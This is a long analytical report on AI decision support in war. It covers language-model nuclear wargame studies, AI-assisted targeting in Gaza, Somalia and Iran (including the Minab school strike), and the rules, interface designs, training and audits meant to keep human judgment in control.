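Jensen and colleagues used a simpler format on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the threat, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to eight models from American and Chinese developers and collected about 380,000 answers. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, but the results do not make a case for using such models in a crisis.

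In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They chose a nuclear option in between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. ERNIE and GLM are both Chinese, so the developer's country doesn't explain the difference between them.

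The answers often changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat two times in five, and two allied staffs each ask it once, they will get conflicting advice 48 per cent of the time, even if their values, data and wording are identical.

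Changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect than changing the description of the threat. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Two allies could therefore buy the same model, describe the same crisis and receive systematically different advice. The difference isn't necessarily an error, because states have different nuclear policies. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

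Language may divide them further. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A Japanese staff and an American one could therefore disagree partly because each had queried a model in its own language.

### From invented crises to real advice

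One objection to all these experiments is that playing a leader in a game isn't the same as advising a real one. A model may escalate because it was trained on many thrillers and Cold War strategy books, or because the rules reward winning. A real leader would also hear from officials, allies and intelligence agencies, and could reject the model's advice, as Petrov rejected his computer's warning.

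The two recent experiments give this objection some support. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every deadline game that Payne ran, but chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The format of the test evidently matters a great deal, so neither figure shows how often the model would recommend a nuclear strike to a president.

Fixed options can also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues' original questions on arms control allowed models only to cooperate or refuse. When the models could reject the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. However, a lack of options can't explain why Payne's models never made a concession, because his list included several.

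The objection is weaker against the findings on instability. If advice changes with a deadline, the language or a second run of the same question, that is a problem for a staff whatever the advice is. Games also resemble some real uses, since headquarters already use language models to draft plans and play opponents in exercises.

These experiments can't show whether a model's tendencies change what people decide. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models' actions with those of governments in real territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. This is a step towards a human benchmark, but the records of those disputes don't include anyone taking a model's advice. Tossell's cadets often changed their minds about whose lives to protect after a single argument, which suggests that people might follow a model on escalation too, though that study had no comparison group without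 advice.

Allied armies could test this fairly cheaply. They could give officers from two countries the same crisis, provide half of each country's officers with advice from a model, and ask everyone at what probability of attack they would scatter the aircraft. The answers given without advice would show how far apart the two countries already are. The answers given with advice would show whether the model had brought them closer together and, if so, whose threshold they had ended up with.

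## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

No army has published a trial of that kind, so the closest test of Johnson's factors is what staffs have done in real wars. This evidence is weak because many things change at once in a war and governments hold most of the records. But enough is public about Gaza, Somalia and Iran to ask how much of the harm to civilians came from trust in software and how much from causes older than AI.

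### Gaza

The Israeli military has used two systems that outsiders often confuse: the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said later that year that the military's targeting software had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza. Before that, he said, the military had produced about 50 a year there.

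Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

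One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. The armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman's name meant the software had made a mistake. Even an alert reviewer could not use this check to rule out a male police officer or aid worker whose phone habits resembled a militant's.

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In part, the military was describing what its rules required, while the officers were describing what they did. Outsiders can't determine how long a typical review took without the system's logs.

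Whether Lavender's score made someone a target also depended on human decisions. Abraham's sources said the number of suspects kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold, and that a looser definition of a militant brought in police and civil defence workers. Commanders, rather than an engineer, therefore controlled the threshold. The sources also said commanders would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The military says it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

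If the officers are right about that limit, it helps explain the 20-second reviews. A commander who accepts 15 bystanders' deaths to kill one junior militant must consider sparing the militant at least 15 times as bad as killing a civilian. By the arithmetic used for the launcher, this commander should attack a lone suspect whenever the chance that he is a militant exceeds 1 / (1 + 15), or about 6 per cent. A list that is right nine times in ten far exceeds that threshold, so a careful review would rarely change the decision. No commander is known to have reasoned this way, and the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions however they weigh these outcomes. But very short reviews can result from how a commander weighs civilian deaths against letting a militant live, even if nobody overrates the software.

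The officers also said the army had told them they could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. As with Patriot, this is better described as an organisation's choice than as automation bias in the person using the system.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026) concludes that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose after the introduction of Maven's algorithms, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. He conducted the investigation, *Maven's dawn*, for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

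In December 2017, Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, according to Manson's reporting, which Shabibi uses for the dates. Its developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the work of fitting Maven into operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, which may be why the military tried new software there.

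The periods before and after December 2017 are hard to compare because the rules had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which gave commanders more freedom to strike. By US Africa Command's count, strikes then rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019. If one strike in ten had harmed civilians throughout, the number of harmful strikes would have risen by 80 per cent even if neither AI nor anything else had changed how the military chose its targets.

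Dividing the harm by the number of strikes would remove that effect, but not the effect of looser rules on the kind of strike commanders approved. The nine months between the change in the rules and Maven's arrival would help separate the two, because the new rules applied then without Maven. If harm per strike jumped in the spring of 2017 and stayed level after December, the rules would be the likelier cause. But nine months of strikes is a small sample, and a single strike with many casualties can skew the average. In September 2016, well before Maven, a US strike in Somalia killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

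A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that didn't, but the military has not released the records needed for this. Shabibi's weaker conclusion, that there is no evidence of AI making strikes safer, is therefore much better supported than any claim that AI caused the increase. That conclusion still counts against the common argument that AI makes war more precise.

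Early versions of Maven may have added errors. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. These figures are old and are weak evidence of how the current system performs.

An accurate detection can still contribute to a wrongful death, as happened in Syria in 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of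 a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then wrongly decided it was a threat. A count of Maven's labelling errors would not include this attack, but AI still contributed to it, because without the detection nobody would have had to decide whether the vehicle was a threat.

### The first day in Iran

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was on a much larger scale. It had more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. According to O'Connor, they included Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that *The Wall Street Journal* put the total for the first days at over 3,000 and warned that human review was underfunded.

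Klare reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which worked inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A similar number of targets were struck, but they were not necessarily the same ones.

One of the buildings that US missiles hit that morning was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran.

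### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. According to Brumfiel (2026), a wall separated them by 2016, and a nearby clinic got its own wall between 2022 and 2024. The school also got a separate entrance.

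In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, was years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

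Staff looked at the site several more times but never corrected the record. In a letter to Hegseth on 24 July 2026, the US senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target and asked what formal procedure an analyst could have used to object (Kaine, 2026). If staff revalidated the target only by confirming that the database still listed the building as military, they could not have found the mistake.

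*The New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up. The imagery may therefore have shown the wall, though a reviewer would have needed an older image to see that anything had changed.

As war approached, analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish. They gave priority to mobile targets, which US forces were likely to strike first, and to sites that threatened American troops, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, which relays a CNN report of 7 July. Fixed sites were a lower priority, so the record for the IRGC facility beside the school was still more than ten years old. Satellite pictures from December 2025 showed dozens of children in the schoolyard.

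Both databases, MIDB and MARS, carried warnings that the information needed updating before use, and a target needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the lists. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

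Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that the first air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 that morning, local time, and that the provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11.16. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the site. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile and reports three impacts in rapid succession.

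On either timeline, the outdated record was not the only planning failure. Analysts had put off checking the site's record because they considered fixed sites less urgent, yet US forces struck it within about an hour and a half of the war's start. The people deciding which records to check evidently had different priorities from the people deciding what to hit first. Nobody has publicly explained how that happened.

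### The number of dead

In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. Airwars (2026) compiled the most detailed record, matching names across dozens of sources and grouping the victims by family.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
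|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| The prosecutor of Minab county, 9 April | 156 | 120 students |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, updated 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |

Several outlets report that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, but the prosecutor treated 168 as the earlier total for all the dead and revised it to 156. The revised total includes 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month-old fetus. An Iranian parliamentary health spokesman had said that about 40 per cent of the bodies could not at first be identified, which probably explains much of the early uncertainty. The best-supported count is now about 157 dead, most of them children aged 13 or younger.

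### What investigators and officials have said

American officials soon knew that their own forces were probably responsible. Within a week the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which pointed to a US strike, CNN reported. But on 7 March President Trump told reporters that the attack was "done by Iran". ProPublica noted that he gave no evidence and that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Two days later Trump promised to accept whatever the inquiry found, according to PolitiFact.

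By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The label was therefore already wrong when Central Command received the target, which matters for judging AI's part in the strike.

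Hegseth's office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment while the inquiry continued. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but said that humans approved the strike, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

An officer from outside Central Command led the full investigation and submitted a version of the report in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July CNN found that Central Command was still holding the report and had shared its findings with only a handful of officers, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

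Leaders had also not ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the available evidence. One of CNN's sources called this "damage control" and traced it to the anger over the agency's assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. But a US official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. If the first source is right, politicisation kept the armed forces from learning why the strike happened, although it did not cause the strike.

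The report was still unpublished on 23 October, and the Pentagon had announced no release date. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also cites a Bloomberg story that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. Meanwhile, the UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime because it targeted a civilian building. The White House maintains that the United States does not target civilians.

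### Maven's recommendation

The main evidence that AI contributed to the attack on the school comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. They said military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

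This conflicts with an earlier report from March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), in which former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said the mistake was human. They said the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The compound in Minab would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance, and probably came from a list that Central Command had built up over decades.

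Both accounts could be true. Albergotti's sources described the start of the error, when people put the site on the list with the wrong label. Bloomberg's sources described a later stage, when Maven drew on those records to recommend what to attack. Albergotti wrote before CNN and Bloomberg had reported what the investigators were finding.

If Maven took the building's purpose from the same database, its recommendation added no new evidence. A planner who felt surer after seeing it would have been counting the database twice. This form of automation bias is rather likely, because a screen that combines many sources gives the impression that they have all been compared with one another.

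David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. This was his own assessment, not the inquiry's, but no published account contradicts it. The military's procedure required a senior officer's approval, and CNN's sources say senior officers gave it.

His remark does little to clear the software or to show that the division of labour worked. But the CNN report weakens one version of the argument about AI. If commanders saw warnings that the intelligence was old and approved the targets to save time, they used their judgment and decided that a delay was worse than the risk of some wrong strikes. Armies promise that humans will make this kind of judgment, and at Minab it went terribly wrong.

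### Bias, organisation, haste or bad intelligence

The reported causes differ in kind and in how well the evidence supports them:

| Reported cause | Best description | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The record still called the school a military site | Ordinary intelligence failure | Officials and people briefed on the inquiry, in several outlets |
| The analyst's note of 2019 never reached the database | Organisation | The *Los Angeles Times*, via The Decoder |
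| Commanders set aside warnings about old data | Pressure for speed | Three unnamed sources, via Harici and CNN |
| Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site | Organisation | Bloomberg, via EconoTimes |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Automation bias | People involved in the internal review, via EconoTimes |

Before the war, cuts under Hegseth had reduced Central Command's specialists in civilian harm from ten people to one full-time employee. There were more than 1,000 targets on the first day, so one person working 12 hours would have had about 43 seconds for each. Ten people would have had about seven minutes, long enough to look up the location on a public map.

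The procedures also had a gap, because US doctrine makes "target vetting", a check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, optional. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command skipped it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

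Shanahan's complaint is about skill lost through neglect, not AI. Cognitive offloading may still have occurred at Minab. If staff used to open each file when drawing up a list by hand, and Maven meant they no longer had to, they lost a chance to notice the date on the record. No published account shows that this happened, so offloading is not in the table.

Johnson's geopolitical factors concern fear of a rival who may act or adopt technology first. The pressure for speed that CNN's sources describe is somewhat different, closer to that of a staff with a deadline than to a race with Iran. The United States chose when to start this war. Surprise was no doubt valuable against Khamenei and against missile launchers that could fire back, but a fixed compound in Minab would still have been there the next day.

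The evidence for over-trust is the thinnest. At Minab, the approving officers could apparently see a warning, so following the recommendation would be a serious error of commission. But officers who went ahead because they were in a hurry didn't necessarily believe the software. Some staff may have believed Maven while their superiors just wanted the list. The inquiry's interviews could probably show who believed the software and who didn't, which is another reason publishing the inquiry matters.

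### What would have happened without AI

The wrong label would have existed without AI and could have led to the same strike. All the main elements of the Minab strike except Maven were present in May 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that the databases used to check targets did not have the embassy's correct location, although it had moved three years earlier. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target before the strike.

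Target lists become less accurate as they age. If, say, one military building in a hundred passes to civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 sites that is never updated will contain about ten wrong records after one year and 96 after ten. Maven didn't create those errors, but a staff that can turn records into strikes in minutes will act on more of them on the first day than a staff that needs hours.

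The most convincing argument that AI made a difference is that a slower headquarters would have had to leave something out of the first wave, and a fixed site that its own analysts considered less urgent was a good candidate. According to testimony that Airwars collected, the school had announced that it was closing because war had begun, and many parents had half an hour or less to get there before the missiles hit. A strike on the same wrong coordinates that evening would probably have hit an empty building.

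A slower staff might not have waited, though. Planners had years to prepare for a war with Iran and could have put the compound in the first wave by hand. The United States opened its 2003 campaign against Iraq with hundreds of cruise missiles, without Maven. The commanders who set aside the warnings could also have used the time AI saved to check the records.

That check need not have taken long. If comparing an old picture with a new one takes half an hour, 50 analysts working ten-hour days could check 1,000 fixed sites in a day, or 3,000 in three. These figures are guesses, and the analysts were busy with other records. Commanders could also have struck the urgent targets on time and left every unchecked fixed site for later, and they would have lost very little by waiting.

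AI might even have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that software would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can compare satellite images and search public information on a scale that people can't. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic check against services like Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for human review.

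These tools help only if someone switches them on. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last day or two and sent any with anomalies for closer analysis by computer vision. The software, which is good at detecting changes, would therefore check only sites where a person had already noticed one. Running the comparison on every target would be much more useful, but commanders had already bypassed existing warnings and might bypass the new ones too.

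Both the claim that AI caused the deaths at Minab and the claim that it played no part in them are weaker than they first looked in March. The school was on the target list because of bad records and because an organisation lost a correction made by its own analyst. It was hit on the first morning because commanders wanted targets quickly and could get more of them with Maven.

In Gaza, by contrast, without Lavender or a similar system, the Israeli military could hardly have listed tens of thousands of individual suspects within weeks, and most of the people Lavender marked by mistake would not have been on any list. Commanders would still have set the limits on civilian deaths, but they would have applied them to strikes on far fewer suspects.

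## Rules, design and training meant to keep judgment human

Most rules on military AI cover weapons that can select their own targets and leave out software that recommends targets to a person. Few of these rules would have applied to the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described in Gaza, or to the warnings that American commanders bypassed before Minab.

### Which rules cover decision support

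The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed forces must test these weapons realistically. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, with exceptions such as supervised guns that defend a ship.

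The directive sets no minimum review time and excludes systems that are not weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A platform like Maven, which only makes recommendations, therefore seems to fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would require Maven to meet the directive's standards for testing and controls. But Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous as long as a person picked each target, and purely semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior officials' approval.

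On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum also ordered a general policy on AI in national security systems, which could cover Maven. US senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the new directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from decision-support systems' recommendations.

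The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which asks states to reduce automation bias, covers AI used for decision support. It calls for training so that the people who use or approve military AI understand its limits and make "context-informed judgments". It is voluntary and does not provide for inspections.

A group of government experts at the United Nations has been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under its draft of May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states are to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That September, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so one state can block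 a text. Even a strong agreement on autonomous weapons would not cover most decision-support systems.

| Rules | Decision support | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | Binds the Pentagon, which can revise it |
| Political Declaration | Covered | Voluntary |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | Mostly outside its subject | Not a treaty |
| Law of war | Covered, like any other means of choosing targets | Binding |

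The last row may matter most. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that armies using AI decision support must therefore take steps to ensure that the software is accurate and reliable. This is a sensible reading, but "feasible" leaves commanders a lot of discretion on the first day of a war.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

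A supplier can also try to set limits through its contract. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept any lawful use of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that Anthropic, whose model Claude was used in Maven, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

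Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that existing law did not adequately protect Americans from AI surveillance. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop and that the chain of command, not the software, is responsible. The June memorandum also prohibits any company from having the ability to disable a system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without government approval.

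Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as largely a response to the legal battle with Anthropic. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, and Breaking Defense reported that the memorandum allows one for Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model used by the National Security Agency.

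The Pentagon has the better argument about authority in wartime. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a supplier that switched off software during an operation could get soldiers killed. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and can reasonably refuse to sell the model for a task it can't do safely. A contract could forbid a use without giving the company an off switch, though the company would then have to rely on the government to obey the contract or on a court to enforce it.

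Neither side's position would have done much to keep people from trusting recommendations too much. Anthropic's limit on weapons covered attacks without human approval, but Claude reportedly suggested targets that people then approved. Claude is also only one part of Maven, as Defense One points out, so one supplier's refusal would not remove the platform.

### Making reviewers check

Interface design can address automation bias more directly. In a 2025 review of 35 studies, mostly of civilian work, Romeo and Conti found that explaining an AI's advice often doesn't make people's decisions more accurate. They also found that designs work best when they prompt people to verify the output.

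Officers can **record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice**. An officer looks at a truck, enters "probably a launcher", and only then sees the software's label. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect AI advice reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment. An army can also use the records to count how often officers switch from right answers to wrong ones. But this does not remove deference, since most people in Holbrook's drone experiment changed their recorded answers when the robot disagreed.

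Looking at each target unaided also takes time. At two minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours of staff time. An army could instead do this for a random tenth of targets. It would have to include some plain images with no yellow box, because the box itself is a form of advice.

**Showing the evidence and its age** helps with both automation bias and cognitive offloading, because the officer can see what a recommendation rests on without opening another database. At Minab, staff had repeatedly revalidated the school as a military site, so displaying only the latest validation date could have made old evidence look new. A useful screen would also have shown when someone last observed the building. The screen should also show when two apparently separate sources come from the same record.

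No published trial has tested such a display in targeting, and the Minab databases already carried warnings that commanders bypassed. A stronger design would hold back any fixed target with old evidence until someone attached a recent image or a named officer signed a waiver giving a reason. Commanders could still accept the risk, but no longer for a whole list with a single click.

**Stating the system's confidence** can help people decide when to rely on it. In a flight simulator experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), instructor pilots used a system that advised them on aircraft icing. Those who saw continually updated ratings of its confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. The West Point cadets also used such information, switching more often when the adviser was fully tested. But a confidence score can mislead if the model is used in a town unlike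 those in its training data. It would also have been little help at Minab, where software could have recognised the building perfectly and still relied on an old record for the building's purpose.

**Planting known errors** is meant to counter the complacency that reliable systems encourage. Airport scanners do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. This might help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a visual search task run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

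An officer who reviews 200 targets a day from a system that errs once in a thousand sees an error about every five days. Planting ten errors per thousand targets would add two a day and let the army measure how many the officer catches. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a team catches 8 of 10 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly lie between about 50 and 95 per cent, while catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71 to 87 per cent. Some planted cases should be correct labels that look doubtful, so that reviewers don't learn to reject everything, and some should be old records attached to clear pictures. The software must remove every planted target before it can reach a unit that fires.

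**Minimum review times** address workload. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a delay and two other designs with 199 people who used AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, some had to answer first, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people rely less on wrong advice than when they were shown only a recommendation and an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that officers would look for ways around them.

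A minimum review time limits how many targets a staff can approve, though it can't make reviewers think. If two people must each spend ten minutes on a target, 20 reviewers working 12-hour days can approve at most 720. A commander who wants 1,000 must find eight more reviewers or leave 280 targets for the next day. Enemy launchers about to fire would need an exception, and the army would have to watch how often staff used it.

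### What training can do

The West Point result suggests that future officers can resist bad advice when they can check it. This is encouraging for training but doesn't show that training works, because the cadets' greater skill at the task may explain part of their lead over the civilians, and their background in AI had no detectable effect.

This is awkward for the Political Declaration, which relies mainly on training to counter automation bias. The Declaration is the only AI-specific text above that clearly covers decision support.

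An army could test whether a course works by assigning officers to it at random. Suppose officers without the course follow 8 per cent of wrong recommendations and the army hopes to halve that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 550 wrong recommendations in each group. If every officer saw ten, each group would need 55 officers, or somewhat more because one officer's answers tend to resemble one another. West Point could run a trial of that size in a single term.

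In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) recommend that, beyond taking a course, operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations for their role, and that units recertify regularly. They also recommend that each unit have an officer who records the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. Recertification could address loss of skill if it included a day with the software switched off, and the records would help one unit learn from another's mistakes. The proposals are modelled partly on existing military safety programmes, but the brief does not present trials of them.

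### More AI to check the AI

US Central Command reportedly chose a different remedy after Minab. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The command also added more open-source intelligence, of the kind that might have revealed the school, and strengthened its procedures for updating information on planned targets before a strike.

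The obvious objection is that staff who trusted Maven's recommendations too much may now trust its checks too much. The reply is that a check using different information will catch different errors. Both can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 target records are wrong:

| Arrangement | Reviewers catch | AI check catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI check | 60% | None | 20 |
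| Good AI check, reviewers stay careful | 60% | 80% | 4 |
| Good AI check, reviewers relax | 20% | 80% | 8 |
| AI check mostly rereads the same records, reviewers relax | 20% | 30% | 28 |

The figures are based on the assumption that the AI and the reviewers miss errors independently. If reviewers relax and catch 20 per cent of errors instead of 60, the AI check has to catch more than half of all errors before the staff catches more than it would without the AI.

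The new open-source information makes the reply fairly strong for a case like Minab, because a business listing doesn't come from the old military database and so can contradict it. The reply is much weaker if another model just rereads the old record and agrees. An enemy could also post a false listing that labels a barracks as a clinic, so a flag should lead to a human check rather than settle the matter.

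Such checks also produce false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 fixed sites are really civilian, and that the software flags 80 per cent of them along with 10 per cent of the military ones. It raises 114 flags, of which 16 are correct. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would take 57 hours, or less than one shift for five people. That is little time to spend on finding 16 civilian buildings, but a commander who sees six false alarms for every true one may well start bypassing the checks.

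Even if the software works well, Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so someone must still do that, or the same wrong record will come back in the next war. Roughly that happened to the analyst's note of 2019. There are also no public figures on how many mistakes the new checks have caught. Palantir now stresses civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), so it has a commercial reason to present the checks favourably. The Pentagon could let an outside group test the updated software on the target list of 28 February, with the Minab school and other known errors left in.

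### Audits, inquiries and agreements

A well-trained officer with a well-designed interface can still approve a bad target because the commander wants 1,000 targets by morning. Training and interface changes affect how a reviewer thinks, but they don't change what earns a promotion, which programme gets funding, or whether a government fears that its rival will strike sooner. A government with that fear can eliminate the minimum review time altogether.

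Even small outside audits could change some of those incentives. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500. If commanders had improperly bypassed warnings in 1 per cent of them, or 135 strikes, an auditor who examined a random 5 per cent of all the strikes would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing every case. A commander who knew this would have a good reason to read the warnings.

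The auditor would need the logs, including the warnings that staff dismissed and the targets they rejected. Without such records, Shabibi could not isolate Maven's effect in Somalia. Auditors would also need protection from the people they audit. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which began in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but that the Trump administration ended it in 2025 and also fired inspectors general. Congress could write an auditor's access and budget into law. As a small step, it already requires notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*), but that directive doesn't clearly cover Maven.

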